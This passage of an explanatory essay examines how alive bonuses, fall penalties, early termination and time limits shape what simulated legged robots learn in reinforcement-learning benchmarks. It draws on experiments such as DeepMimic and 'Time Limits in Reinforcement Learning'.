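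Removing the bonus helped ARS discover walking but stopped TD3 from doing so, possibly because TD3 discounts future rewards and ARS does not. In the earlier example of a steady hopper and a lunging one, discounting at γ = 0.99 made lunging the better choice unless the robot got a bonus. Without discounting, the steady hopper earns 1,000 over a whole episode and the lunging one only 200, even with no bonus. In ARS, a robot that falls therefore already loses the large reward for the distance it would have covered, and adding a bonus mostly rewards standing.

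Neither paper isolates this effect, and the two experiments also differ in simulator, robot, type of policy and method of exploration. The general conclusion has more support. *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi, 2020) tested both PPO and evolution strategies, and found that a reward function tuned for one kind of algorithm doesn't necessarily suit the other. Evolution strategies, like ARS, make random changes to a policy's weights and keep what scores well.

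Other researchers who use evolution strategies also removed the alive bonus, as Mania and colleagues did. *ClipUp* (2020) reports that agents learned to stand still on Walker2d and Humanoid, and removed the bonus from both. In *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) subtracted Humanoid's bonus of 5 points per step because it encouraged policies that stood on one spot until time ran out.

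In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, removing the bonus did not produce good walking. They compared their own method, which trains on short and full-length episodes at once, with an ordinary evolution strategy and with one whose episodes grow longer during training. After 40 million simulated steps on Humanoid without the bonus, their method averaged 345 points and the ordinary strategy averaged 137. At 83 points per metre, 137 points is less than two metres of travel, before penalties. The ordinary strategy and the one with growing episodes had identical scores, because no agent stayed up long enough to reach the shorter time limit, which began at 250 steps. These humanoids fell early instead of standing still. Longer training might have got them walking, since ARS needed about 140,000 episodes to reach a score of 6,000.

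Zhang and colleagues kept the bonus on the other robots, and some of those also seem to have learned to stand. On Hopper, the ordinary evolution strategy averaged 1,178 after 8 million steps, with a standard deviation of only 34 over 20 runs. A hopper that stands for a whole episode earns 1,000, so hoppers that stay up and creep or lean forward would probably score slightly more, with little variation between runs. Hoppers that really hop and sometimes fall would produce a much wider spread, as their own method did, with an average of 2,158 and a standard deviation of 1,016. A learner can leave this plateau. The strategy with growing episodes also started low, at 1,266, but it had reached 3,223 by 16 million steps, when the ordinary strategy was still at 1,305.

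### Standing still without an alive bonus

A penalty for falling can also teach an agent to stand still. Zhang and colleagues also trained BipedalWalker, another two-legged robot in Gym. It earns a little over 300 points for reaching the end of a course and loses 100 if it falls. A walker that falls must therefore cover about a third of the course to score as much as one that never moved.

With legs of the normal length, the ordinary evolution strategy averaged 8 points after 80 million steps, with a standard deviation below 4. With legs 50% longer, it averaged just under 13 after 90 million steps, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. An agent that fell would normally have ended far below zero, so the robots in nearly all of these runs must have stayed up and hardly moved. The scores don't prove this, since a walker could in principle gain about 110 points and then lose 100, but twenty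 separate runs are unlikely to have all fallen at the same point. The task has no constant reward for staying upright, but the undiscounted penalty of 100 for falling had an equivalent effect and discouraged the risks that walking requires.

A reward can also give points for a part of walking that the agent can perform on the spot. The osim-rl competition asked entrants to make a simulated human body walk in directions given by a map. A participant complained on the project's discussion page that the reward did not require walking, because the positive points came from the alive bonus and the duration of footsteps (luckeciano, in *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?*). An agent could therefore step in place, or take a single footstep that lasted the whole episode. In one test, his agent took one footstep, earned 47 points and lost only about 10 for effort and for missing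 the target velocity. He feared that top entries might not walk at all, and suggested at least changing the reward's weights.

He first argued that standing at the start would incur no penalty because the target velocity there was zero, but he withdrew that claim after checking. The remaining evidence is one run by one participant, with no walking agent's score for comparison, so his statement that the agent could get "almost all the possible reward" this way is unproven. The formula is still flawed, because a bonus that an agent can collect without moving needs an equal or larger penalty for not moving, and here the penalty was about a fifth of the gain.

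The same behaviour still turns up in recent work on legged robots. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes training a controller to follow velocity commands over difficult ground such as stepping stones and balance beams. The reward has terms for following the command and terms that penalise behaviours leading to termination. On the hardest terrain, a policy trained from scratch often stops short of an obstacle. Stopping loses some of the reward for following the command, but an unskilled robot that tries to cross usually falls and loses all later reward. A robot may also wait or dive because of the time limit, as *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes.

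### Falling to stop the penalties

In the forward dives described so far, the robot earns points for its speed until it hits the ground, and it would earn more if it could stay up, so it isn't diving to end the episode. In *deliberate falling*, the robot would lose points with each further step, so it ends the episode to stop the loss. This is easy to predict from the arithmetic, but published experiments with hand-written rewards contain few clear cases.

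In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, the source of the benchmark's Ant, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) trained a two-legged and a four-legged robot with rewards for forward speed and penalties for squared torque and squared impact force. An episode ended if the robot's body sank below a set height. To encourage longer episodes, they added a constant reward per step of 0.2 for the biped and 0.05 for the quadruped. They warned that without it, the penalties "might" lead to a policy that ends episodes as quickly as possible.

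The word "might" marks this as a precaution, though people could easily cite the passage as a report of robots that learned to fall. Schulman and colleagues report no run without the constant, so the paper can't show whether the robots would have fallen on purpose.

In "High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation", a simulated biped earned as much for staying up as for moving at 0.2 metres per second. In Gym's Humanoid, the equivalent speed is 4 metres per second. At the discount factors that worked best for the biped, between 0.99 and 0.995, an alive bonus of 0.2 per step is equivalent to a penalty of 20 to 40 for falling. Ignoring impacts, a motionless biped would still earn a positive reward until the torques at its ten joints averaged roughly 45 newton-metres each. The bonus was therefore large enough to make standing still better than falling, but small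 enough to leave speed as the main source of reward. The paper describes the gait the biped learned as fast, smooth and stable.

A third task in the same paper has no constant reward for continuing, even though its reward can never be positive. The biped starts on its back and has to get up, and it loses points according to how far its head is from a height of 1.5 metres and how much torque it uses. Only the two walking tasks end an episode when the body is too low. A biped that is trying to get up can't escape the penalties by staying down, so it doesn't need the constant.

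The clearest demonstration is *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019), which simulates a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The cost at each step is the square of the pendulum's angle from vertical plus a weighted square of the torque. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the torque is θ times the angle. A plot of average cost against θ therefore shows all the local optima without relying on any learning algorithm.

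Without early termination, the plot has two low points. One is the best policy, with θ at about −0.1, which pushes the rod back towards vertical just hard enough to cancel gravity. The other is near θ = 0, where the motor does almost nothing and the rod hangs down. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare this second policy to a humanoid that lies on the ground to save effort, a behaviour they say is easy to produce by making the effort penalty too large.

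Hämäläinen and colleagues then ended each episode when the rod tilted by more than 2 radians, about 115 degrees. This removed the local optimum at the hanging policy but created a new one at θ = 0.5. A positive θ makes the motor push the rod in the direction it is already falling. This policy incurs a high cost for a short time, until the rod crosses the limit and the episode ends, which they describe as a way to avoid accumulating more costs.

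This shows that the incentive can make a policy that ends episodes a local optimum, though not the global one, in an otherwise sensible task. Whether a learner ends up there depends on where it starts. A learner that starts with θ slightly below zero would move towards balancing, while one that starts with a sufficiently positive θ would learn to push the rod over. A neural network with thousands of weights may have more ways to avoid such a local optimum or more ways to reach it, and we can't determine which from a policy with one parameter.

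Hämäläinen and colleagues list three remedies: the terminal penalty, the alive bonus, and turning each cost c into a reward e^(−c), which is 1 when the cost is zero and shrinks towards 0 as the cost grows. This reward is never negative, so the agent can't increase its total reward by ending an episode early, and the designer doesn't have to tune a bonus or a penalty. They suggest this as a good default, although it slowed the search in their own pendulum tests, where they optimised sequences of actions directly. Some robot-training code gets a similar guarantee by setting the total reward for a step to zero whenever it would be negative. Hämäläinen and colleagues also felt that earlier papers had not emphasised enough the danger of combining termination with negative rewards.

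### Telling a deliberate fall from a clumsy one

Agents are unlikely to fall deliberately in the standard Gym tasks, because the alive bonuses were large enough from the beginning. Hopper's reward is almost never negative, and a Humanoid that does nothing useful still earns nearly 5 points per step. Subtracting the bonus could create an incentive to fall. Without it, an Ant that acts randomly loses about 1.33 points per step and would score higher by ending the episode. Mania and colleagues trained Ant without the bonus and don't mention this behaviour. One reason may be that ARS starts with all its weights at zero, so the first policy applies no torque and loses almost no reward. Ending the episode then gains almost nothing, and the learner can only improve by moving forward.

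Short episodes aren't evidence that a robot has learned to fall, since every untrained walking robot falls within a second or two. Convincing evidence would show episodes becoming shorter than an untrained robot's while the return rises, then lengthening when the researcher adds a terminal penalty or an alive bonus. The Humanoid results without an alive bonus don't meet the first condition. Those robots fell early, but their average scores were positive and roughly tripled between 10 and 40 million steps, from 45 to 137 for the ordinary evolution strategy. They were getting further before each fall and had no penalties to escape by falling.

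## Why do benchmarks stop the episode when the robot falls?

Early termination lets a robot escape penalties by falling, so designers need a good reason to include it. One reason, derived earlier, is that a robot that falls loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. The other is that a fallen robot goes straight back to its starting position instead of lying on the floor until time runs out, so the algorithm trains almost entirely on data from robots that are still on their feet. Most experiments switch these two effects on or off together, which makes it hard to tell which matters more.

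### Without the rule, most of the data would show a robot on the floor

Suppose an untrained hopper falls after 60 steps of a 1,000-step episode. Hopper can't stand up again, so without early termination it would lie on the ground for the other 940 steps, and 94% of the data would come from a situation that a competent hopper never encounters. With early termination, 1 million training steps would include about 16,700 attempts at hopping instead of 1,000. The imbalance in the data would affect algorithms such as TD3 and SAC for longer, because they store past steps, often the latest million, and keep training on them after the robot has improved.

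Peng et al. (2018) noted in *DeepMimic* that researchers widely used early termination but rarely measured its effect. They argued that without it, samples of a character "struggling on the ground in vain" would dominate the early data, and the neural network would devote much of its capacity to them. They compared this to class imbalance in supervised learning, where a classifier trained mostly on photographs of cats learns little about dogs.

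DeepMimic tested the claim on a simulated humanoid that learns to copy short clips of recorded human movement, such as walking, kicks and flips. On each step the humanoid earns a reward between 0 and 1 for matching the clip. Joint angles count for 65% of this reward, joint velocities for 10%, the positions of the hands and feet for 15%, and the body's centre of mass for 10%. The reward is never negative, so the humanoid can't gain by ending an episode early. The episode ends if certain body parts, such as the torso or head, touch the ground.

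Peng and colleagues also started each episode at a randomly chosen frame of the clip instead of the usual first frame, so training for a backflip sometimes begins in mid-air. The table gives the final scores with one or both techniques switched on, as rounded percentages of the highest possible return.

| Motion | Random starts only | Early termination only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 38% | 73% | 79% |
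| Sideflip | 36% | 72% | 82% |
| Spinkick | 36% | 86% | 85% |
| Walk | 97% | 98% | 98% |

Removing early termination from training more than halved the scores on the three acrobatic motions and made almost no difference to walking. The tests ran without early termination, so the low scores reflect what the humanoid had learned. Peng and colleagues describe local optima in which the humanoid falls over and then imitates the movement while lying on the ground. This is probably rewarded because joint angles and velocities account for three quarters of the reward, and a body can match many of them lying down.

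Most of these figures come from a single training run each, although Peng and colleagues say they saw consistent behaviour across several. The scores can also mislead. The backflip policy trained from a fixed start scored 73%, but it learned to make a small backward hop and stay upright instead of flipping.

Peng and colleagues say the miming stopped because touching the ground was heavily penalized. That is plausible, since miming earns roughly 36% of the maximum reward when the episode continues and nothing when it ends. But ending the episode also removed time on the floor from the training data, and their experiment can't separate the two effects.

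### The permitted range also prescribes a posture

Hopper's reward formula has no term for posture, but its fall rule ends the episode once the torso tilts by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. A hopper that reaches the official reward threshold averages 3.8 points per step. An equally fast hopper that pitched forward to 12 degrees on every landing, with the first landing at step 50, would earn about 190 points instead of 3,800, even though it would never have hit the ground. The agent therefore learns to hop with an upright torso, which the reward formula alone does not explain.

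The other robots have their own limits. Walker2d may lean five times as far as Hopper. Humanoid has to keep its torso at least a metre above the ground, so it can't crawl. Ant's upper limit of 1 metre rules out high leaps. DeepMimic's rule is much looser about posture, because the humanoid can lean any amount as long as its torso stays off the ground, and the motion clips teach it what posture to hold. The rule still has to suit the skill. Peng and colleagues also taught the humanoid to roll, crawl and get up from the floor, and a ban on torso contact would make some of those motions impossible.

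Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, call a limit *loose* if the best policy would respect it anyway, and *tight* if the limit changes which policy is best. A pool of lava between the agent and its goal is a tight limit, because the shortest route runs through it. They class the fall rules of Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid as loose, reasoning that a robot that moves as fast as possible won't fall. This is convincing for falling itself, but less obviously true of an 11-degree lean, since runners lean forward to accelerate and a hopper might do the same if the rule allowed it.

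### Training without the alive bonus

Sun and colleagues compared training with and without early termination on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, after removing the alive bonus from the training reward. With the bonus, a robot whose episodes never ended early would have collected the full 1,000 or 5,000 points whatever it did, making the comparison unfair. They put the bonus back for the final evaluation.

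Sun and colleagues trained two algorithms, plain TD3 and their own extension of it, Context TD3, which adds a small network with a memory that summarises the robot's most recent states, actions and rewards. Both learned to move forward on all three robots when a fall ended the episode, but neither succeeded on any of them when it didn't. The results were published as learning curves without a table of final scores, so the size of the gap is hard to state exactly.

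This result seems to conflict with that of the Bullet walker described earlier. Reda and colleagues also trained that walker with TD3, and it ended up falling forward when it had no alive bonus. In the MuJoCo tasks, TD3 managed without the bonus as long as a fall ended the episode. The two walkers differ in simulator, body and penalties, and neither experiment shows which difference is responsible. Together, the experiments suggest that early termination matters more than the bonus, at least for TD3.

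Sun and colleagues think that early termination helps because it shrinks the set of states that the agent has to learn about, and they back this with a bound for simple tasks. The bound concerns *regret*, the total reward a learner misses compared with the best policy. Take a task with S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and no randomness. Some task of this size costs any algorithm a regret of at least 2HSA, and a good algorithm never does worse than that. Now suppose that S_c of the states are invalid and that the agent can't leave them once it enters. Ending the episode there merges them all into one absorbing state, which leaves S − S_c + 1 states. The worst-case regret without termination is therefore larger by a factor of at least

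S / (S − S_c + 1)

With 1,000 states, 600 of which are fallen ones, the factor is about 2.5. The formula leaves out the further saving from terminated episodes being shorter. But it compares worst cases, and the hardest task with 1,000 states may be nothing like a robot learning to hop. A robot with continuous joint angles also has uncountably many states, so the bound is better read as an explanation than as a prediction.

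Keeping the agent away from bad states also restricts what it sees, a problem Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. In a small navigation task, they compared an agent moving at random in an open space with one whose episode ended whenever it touched lava. The second agent saw only a small area around its starting point. A policy trained this way may behave badly as soon as it strays slightly outside familiar territory, and it gets little practice there because straying ends the episode. They addressed this with the memory network, which clearly beat plain TD3 when every episode began at the same point and learned faster on the three robots.

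The 11-degree rule ends the episode when the hopper leans any further, so a hopper trained under it never practises recovering from 12 degrees. Peng and colleagues handled recovery by training separate policies on clips of people getting up. Whenever the humanoid fell, a selection rule based on each policy's estimated value switched to one of them.

### Resets help even when they don't punish anything

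A reset that happens at random, whatever the robot is doing, can't penalize falling. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Yi Wan, Dmytro Korenkevych and Zheqing Zhu tested such resets on tasks that never end. They had to leave out Hopper because no algorithm can guarantee a good policy if one mistake can leave the robot on the floor forever. They used five tasks in which the agent can always recover in principle, including a swimming robot, a humanoid that has to stand up, and an Ant with a wider range of leg motion so that it could turn itself over.

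In an experiment with ten runs of 3 million steps for each algorithm, none of DDPG (an older relative of TD3), TD3, SAC and PPO learned a reasonable policy in most runs on the swimmer, the humanoid or the modified Ant. The next experiment added resets that returned the robot to its starting position with a fixed probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 on every step. These resets barely change the incentives. A reset chance of 0.001 per step affects the agent's choices in the same way as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.989.

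SAC's gain over a random policy nevertheless grew by 1,384% on the swimmer, 201% on the humanoid and 150% on the modified Ant. PPO's grew by only 9%, 13% and 34% on the same tasks. These figures take the best of the three reset probabilities for each algorithm, so they slightly overstate the benefit of resets, and not every difference was statistically significant.

Wan and colleagues traced the improvement to two causes. When trained with DDPG, the humanoid settled into one low position and stayed there for long stretches, although it was physically able to leave. Random resets moved it out of that position. The swimmer had the opposite problem and strayed too far. Its simulator doesn't wrap the angle of the front segment, and over the first million steps that angle drifted from 0 to about −50 radians, or eight full turns. The neural network therefore received a different input for the same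 orientation after each turn.

To check this explanation, they wrapped the angle so that a full turn returned it to the same value, which doesn't change the physics. DDPG, TD3 and SAC then improved by 1,608%, 347% and 1,027% without any resets. So on the swimmer, much of the benefit of resets came from keeping the observations within a familiar range. This is good evidence that resets help through the data alone, though it comes from robots that, unlike Hopper and Walker2d, don't topple over.

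### When a fall costs 10 points and the robot starts again

For the standard walking robots, Wan and colleagues kept the fall rule but changed its consequences. A fall returned the robot to its starting position, subtracted 10 points and counted as an ordinary step, so the algorithm kept bootstrapping across it. There was no time limit. A trained hopper that falls in this version loses 10 points plus whatever it misses while getting back up to speed, compared with nearly 400 points in the usual version.

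As in the continuing version of pole balancing, the alive bonus no longer penalizes falling. The data still contains no examples of a robot lying on the floor.

All four algorithms could still learn to move. Wan and colleagues compared these policies with ones trained in the usual way, where rewards after a fall don't count, by running both for 10,000 steps in the version with restarts. The table shows the results for SAC, which did best overall.

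| Robot | Reward per step, usual training | Falls, usual training | Reward per step, training with restarts | Falls, training with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3.96 | 11.0 | 4.20 | 52.3 |
| Walker2d | 5.01 | 23.9 | 5.79 | 91.1 |
| Ant | 4.75 | 1.1 | 7.22 | 2.6 |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 1.4 | 8.01 | 163.5 |

Across the four algorithms and five robots, training with restarts gave higher reward in 16 of 20 cases. It also led to more falls in 11 of the 12 cases with Hopper, Walker2d or Humanoid.

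The agents' behaviour is clearest in Humanoid, where a fall every 61 steps is one every 0.9 seconds. If we subtract the alive bonus of 5 and ignore effort and contact penalties, the rewards imply a speed of about 2.5 metres per second for the humanoid that keeps falling and 0.9 for the one that stays up. The agent had learned to throw itself forward, fall, and do it again. Under these rules that was the better strategy, because a lunge earns more than a slow walk and a fall loses only 10 points.

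Wan and colleagues then changed the penalty for a fall to 1 point or 100. With a penalty of 1, the humanoid trained with SAC fell 215 times in 10,000 steps. With a penalty of 100, it fell about twice, and its reward per step, excluding the penalties, was almost the same, at 7.61 against 7.64. It also ran more than twice as fast as the humanoid trained in the usual way. With TD3, the larger penalty raised the reward per step from 6.21 to 7.78 and cut the falls from 275 to about 6.

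Raising the penalty for falling didn't help in every case. With a 100-point penalty, PPO's humanoid still fell 112 times and earned less reward than before. Ant did worse with three of the four algorithms, and SAC's Walker2d fell more often, though the number of falls varied widely between runs. Wan and colleagues conclude that the penalty is partly a description of the task and partly a setting the designer has to tune for the algorithm. They leave open how to choose it.

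These results weaken the idea that the agent must lose all future reward when it falls. With the filter, a modest penalty for falling was enough for most of the robots to learn, and the full loss may even have made the humanoid too cautious. Training with restarts also removed the time limit, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the penalty.

### Letting the agent decide when to restart

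Wan and colleagues also removed the fall rule and gave the agent an extra action, a number between 0 and 1 that set the probability of restarting on that step. The agent then had to learn for itself which positions were hopeless.

On Hopper, this worked about as well as the built-in rule. DDPG earned 4.09 points per step with its own restarts and 4.10 with the predefined ones. This is some evidence that the 11-degree limit is loose, since an agent free to lean further found no faster way to hop. However, this was only one algorithm trained for 3 million steps, and it may have missed a faster way. The two versions also scored about the same in many other cases, and PPO did better on Ant and HalfCheetah when it chose its own restarts.

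Humanoid was the exception, and all four algorithms did considerably worse there. DDPG's final policy earned 4.10 per step, less than the roughly 4.6 that random actions earn with the fall rule in place. It restarted about 3,100 times in 10,000 steps, although this number varied a lot between runs. Most of the other algorithms were still improving slowly when training stopped. Humanoid has far more possible positions than the other robots, so an agent has more to learn before it can tell a stumble from a fall. With a fall rule, the agent doesn't have to learn that distinction itself.

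### The cheetah that can't fall

HalfCheetah doesn't end the episode when the robot falls, and its reward doesn't distinguish running on its feet from sliding on its back. If an agent flips over early in training and learns to push itself forward on its back, small improvements to the sliding earn more reward, while turning back over earns nothing extra until the agent has also learned to run. Sliding can therefore become a local optimum, and the score alone won't show that the agent is sliding.

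The other robots can't do this. A hopper's episode ends when it flips over, before it can practise moving on its back. HalfCheetah doesn't necessarily need this rule, though Hopper seems to. A flipped cheetah can still move and may right itself, so the steps after a flip have some value as training data, and agents do learn to run on this task without early termination.

Wan and colleagues added a flip rule to their HalfCheetah, with the same 10-point penalty. Policies trained with SAC in the usual way, where each flip ends the episode, still flipped about 7 times in 10,000 steps. Policies trained with restarts flipped 0.3 times and ran faster, at 13.1 points per step against 8.6. The counts are small and vary between runs, but a rate of 7 in 10,000 would put a flip in many of the benchmark's 1,000-step episodes, and the standard version doesn't record flips.

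### A planner has to know the fall rule

All of the algorithms so far learn directly from what the simulator returns, including when the episode ends, so they don't need a definition of a fall. Other methods first learn a *model*, usually a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. They then try out many action sequences inside the model and carry out the one with the highest predicted reward. Such a model predicts one state after another and has no built-in way to end an episode.

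A planner that looks 30 steps ahead can compare the two invented hoppers from earlier, one moving steadily at 1 metre per second and the other lunging at 2.5. With the alive bonus, steady hopping earns 2 points per step, or 60 over the plan, while lunging earns 3.5 per step. If the planner's model leaves out the fall rule, the predicted hopper can keep moving and collecting the bonus after it falls, for a total of up to 105. The planner then always chooses to lunge, and the real hopper falls every time.

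Giving the planner the termination rule may not be enough to prevent a fall, because the planner doesn't count the thousands of points the hopper could earn after the 30-step plan ends. A lunge that ends in a fall k steps ahead now earns 3.5k points, which is still more than 60 when k is at least 18. The planner therefore rejects the lunge only when the fall is at most 17 steps (0.14 seconds) away, and by then it may be too late to prevent it. Subtracting 100 points for a predicted fall fixes this, because even the longest lunge that ends in a fall within the plan then earns no more than 5 points. Adding an estimate of the value of the plan's last state would have a similar effect.

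Stopping every episode at the fall helps other algorithms by filtering their data, but it can hurt those that learn a model of the dynamics. The model never trains on a fallen robot, so its predictions beyond that point are guesses. A planner that ignores the termination rule will search through these guesses for high rewards and may well find some that don't exist. If it applies the rule, small errors near the limit become important. Hopper's tilt limit is 0.2 radians, so an error of 0.02 in the predicted tilt can make a safe hop count as a fall, or a fall count as safe. Researchers in this area call this the early-termination dilemma.

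For the Gym robots, at least, it is easy to give a planner the termination rule. Hopper's height and tilt are both among its eleven observations, so a few lines of code can check every predicted state. But the planner then starts with information that an algorithm like SAC has to learn from experience.

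## What do time limits do to an agent's behaviour and training?

How a hopper should behave as it nears step 1,000 depends on its task. If the task is to travel as far as possible in eight seconds, nothing after step 1,000 matters, and the hopper should throw itself forward at the end. If the task is to hop indefinitely, the time limit only resets the simulation now and then during training, and a dive at step 1,000 would ruin everything that follows.

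The Gym tasks mix fixed-length and endless objectives. Their published scores cover a fixed period, but discounted training in which the agent can't see the time remaining suits an endless task better. Pardo and colleagues studied both kinds of task and argued that standard training code suits neither, because it treats running out of time as if the robot had fallen.

### A task that needs a clock

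"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" presents the Last Moment problem, which has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and each step there gives a reward of −1. The episode stops after T steps.

With a time limit T of 10 steps, an agent that jumps on the first step earns 1 and then loses 9, for a total of −8. Jumping on the ninth step gives 0, and jumping on the tenth gives 1. The best plan is therefore to wait for nine steps and jump on the last one, because the episode then ends before the trap gives any penalty.

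An agent that observes only "A" can't follow this plan, because the first step and the tenth look the same to it. The best it can do is stay in A, which earns 0. Always jumping earns −8, and jumping at random is also worse than staying, since the agent will usually jump too early. The exception is an episode of two steps, where an agent that tosses a coin on each step averages 0.25.

### One observation, two targets

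A hidden clock also confuses the estimate of future reward. Take the trained hopper that earns 3.8 on every step, and suppose that its posture at step 500 looks exactly like its posture at step 1,000. If the code treats the time limit as a termination, the target includes the value of the next state at step 500 but not at step 1,000. The network can output only one value for both, so it settles on an average. With one-step targets and a time-out on one step in every 1,000, that average V satisfies

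V = 3.8 + 0.99 × 0.999 × V

which gives about 346. If the hopper's job is to go on for ever, the correct value is 380. If its job ends at step 1,000, the correct value falls from about 380 on the first step to 3.8 on the last, and no constant can match it.

Lowering every estimate by 9% would do little harm, since the agent chooses actions by comparing their estimates. The harm more likely comes from occasional targets that are over 300 points too low and that can't be predicted from the observation. The conflict also grows with the discount factor. Without discounting, the same calculation gives a constant 3,800, which is right on the first step and a thousand times too high on the last.

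Pardo and colleagues point out that the conflict changes as the agent learns. If a robot always stays in one state, the episode appears to have a 1-in-T chance of ending there, but if the robot always leaves that state, the episode never ends in it. A beginner that falls within a second never reaches the time limit. As it improves, time-outs become common, and states that used to have a good future sometimes appear to have none.

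### A remedy for each job

For a task with a real deadline, Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to the observation. The value estimate then depends on both the state and the clock, and the target y for a step with reward r is

y = r, if the episode ends for any reason

y = r + γV(next state, remaining time − 1), otherwise

The time limit still counts as an ending, but the network can now see it coming, so the targets no longer contradict each other.

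For a task without a deadline, they leave the observation alone and keep bootstrapping at the limit:

y = r, if the robot falls

y = r + γV(next state), otherwise, including at the time limit

They call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*.

| Treatment | Target at a fall | Target at the time limit | Job it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clock, time limit counts as a fall | r | r | neither |
| Remaining time in the observation | r | r | a fixed period |
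| Bootstrapping at the time limit | r | r + γV(next state) | an indefinite period |

The three treatments behave differently on a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. The agent loses 1 point for each move and none for staying put. Each episode starts in a random cell and lasts at most three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained the agents with tabular Q-learning, which stores values in a table instead of using a neural network.

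The agent with a clock headed for the nearest goal if it had time to reach it and otherwise stayed put. The agent that bootstrapped at the limit always headed for the 50-point goal, however far away it was, which is right if there is no real deadline. The agent with neither remedy always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time.

The agent's mistake comes from value spreading from cell to cell. Away from the goals, each cell's value is about two thirds of the discounted value of its best neighbour, minus the penalty for the move. A cell four moves from the 50-point goal therefore has a value of about 12, although the agent cannot reach the goal from there in a three-step episode.

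### With a clock, the hopper dives

Pardo and colleagues then compared agents with and without access to the remaining time on 19 of Gym's MuJoCo tasks. Agents with access received it as an extra number between −1 and 1. Both versions used the PPO code from OpenAI Baselines, a collection of reference implementations, with its published settings and ten random seeds per task. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, except in a reaching task with a limit of 50.

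At a discount factor of 0.99, agents with and without a clock often learned equally well at first, but then the one without a clock levelled off, for example on Walker2d and Humanoid. One would expect this if time-outs matter only once the robot can stay up. Without discounting, the agent without a clock often did drastically worse. On InvertedPendulum, a pole-balancing task, the agent with a clock correctly learned that the expected return shrinks as time runs out, while the agent without one learned a constant. Pardo and colleagues present the comparison as learning curves, so the sizes of the gains are hard to state exactly.

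In Hopper episodes of 300 steps (2.4 seconds), the agent with a clock also learned to leap forward just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The episode ends before the agent falls, so the fall doesn't reduce its reward. Hopper earns 125 points per metre, so every ten centimetres gained in the leap adds 12.5 points. If the task had no time limit, the agent would give up nearly 400 points by falling.

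This dive is optimal under the benchmark's scoring, much like the humanoid that can push its score past 5,000 by toppling forward at the very end. It is poor behaviour if the aim is a robot that can hop. A researcher who adds a clock to raise a benchmark score may therefore get a policy that is worse at locomotion.

With no discounting, the agent without a clock learned to stay in place and collect the alive bonus rather than dive. The bonus is worth 300 points over such an episode, while hopping at the speed needed for the official threshold would earn 1,140. An undiscounted sum favours standing over short lunges, which partly explains why the agent stood still. But the agent with a clock had the same bonus and kept moving, so the unstable value estimates seem to have contributed as well.

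With a clock, an agent can also learn when to take risks. In another of their tasks, a driver is stuck behind a queue of cars, nine slots from an exit, and earns 1 point for reaching it. Staying in the queue advances the car one slot 50% of the time. Overtaking advances it 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. With plenty of time, staying in the queue is safer. With only nine steps at the start, the driver would reach the exit 0.2% of the time by staying in the queue and 13% of the time by overtaking on every step. PPO with a clock learned to switch between the two actions as time ran down. Without a clock, it learned a fixed mixture of them that depended on the random seed.

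### Without a deadline, the hopper keeps going

To test the other remedy, Pardo and colleagues modified PPO to keep bootstrapping when an episode reached its time limit. They trained it on Hopper and Walker2d in short episodes, then let the trained robots run for up to a million steps. For comparison, they trained standard PPO in the same short episodes and in episodes of the usual 1,000 steps.

Bootstrapping at the limit gave significantly better results on both robots. In the most striking example, a hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps, or 1.6 seconds, learned to hop for at least a million steps, which is more than two hours. (The paper's introduction gives 200 steps, but its description of the experiment gives 300.) A hopper can learn this from short episodes because its gait repeats. It has already been in the posture it reaches at step 200, for example at step 50, so the value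 estimate there rests on experience.

The learning curves are weaker evidence of endurance than the two-hour hop. They show the discounted return, and with a discount factor of 0.99, rewards after step 500 make up less than 1% of it, so a hopper that fell after ten seconds would score almost the same as one that hopped for two hours. Pardo and colleagues don't report how many of the ten runs lasted a million steps.

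"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" (Pardo et al., 2018) includes a task with no falls. A ball pushes a cube to a target and earns 1 point, and the target then moves. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. If the code treats the time limit as a termination, the agent learns little about the value of reaching a second target. With bootstrapping at the limit, the agent reached far more targets.

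The remedy also explained an earlier finding by Zhang and Sutton that algorithms reusing past steps, as TD3 and SAC do, can learn badly if their buffer of stored steps is large. One of their examples was a grid in which the agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step until it reaches a goal, with a limit of 200 steps. If running out of time counts as a termination, the penalties stop, so the places where the agent ran out of time look better than they are. This is an implicit reward for failing to reach the goal. As the agent improves, it runs out of time in different places, but the old records stay in the buffer.

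Pardo and colleagues reproduced the harm over 30 random seeds, then changed only the algorithm's handling of the time limit, so that it bootstrapped there. Learning became much faster, and buffer size made almost no difference.

Bootstrapping requires a reliable estimate of the last state's value. If every episode starts from the same place and stops before the robot reaches most of its environment, no later experience corrects the estimate at the time limit. Pardo and colleagues suggest starting episodes from varied positions to avoid this.

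They also list reasons why agents often do well without either remedy. The limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, the observation may contain a hint about the time, such as the distance travelled, or the discount factor may be low enough to hide the problem.

### The same remedy with TD3 and on a four-legged robot

Reda and colleagues tested bootstrapping at the time limit with TD3 on the Bullet tasks, with ten runs per setting. Performance improved significantly, most clearly on Ant and HalfCheetah, the robots that reach the time limit most readily. This is expected, because the code can only mislabel a time-out if one happens. The results also show that the problem isn't limited to PPO, which Pardo and colleagues used.

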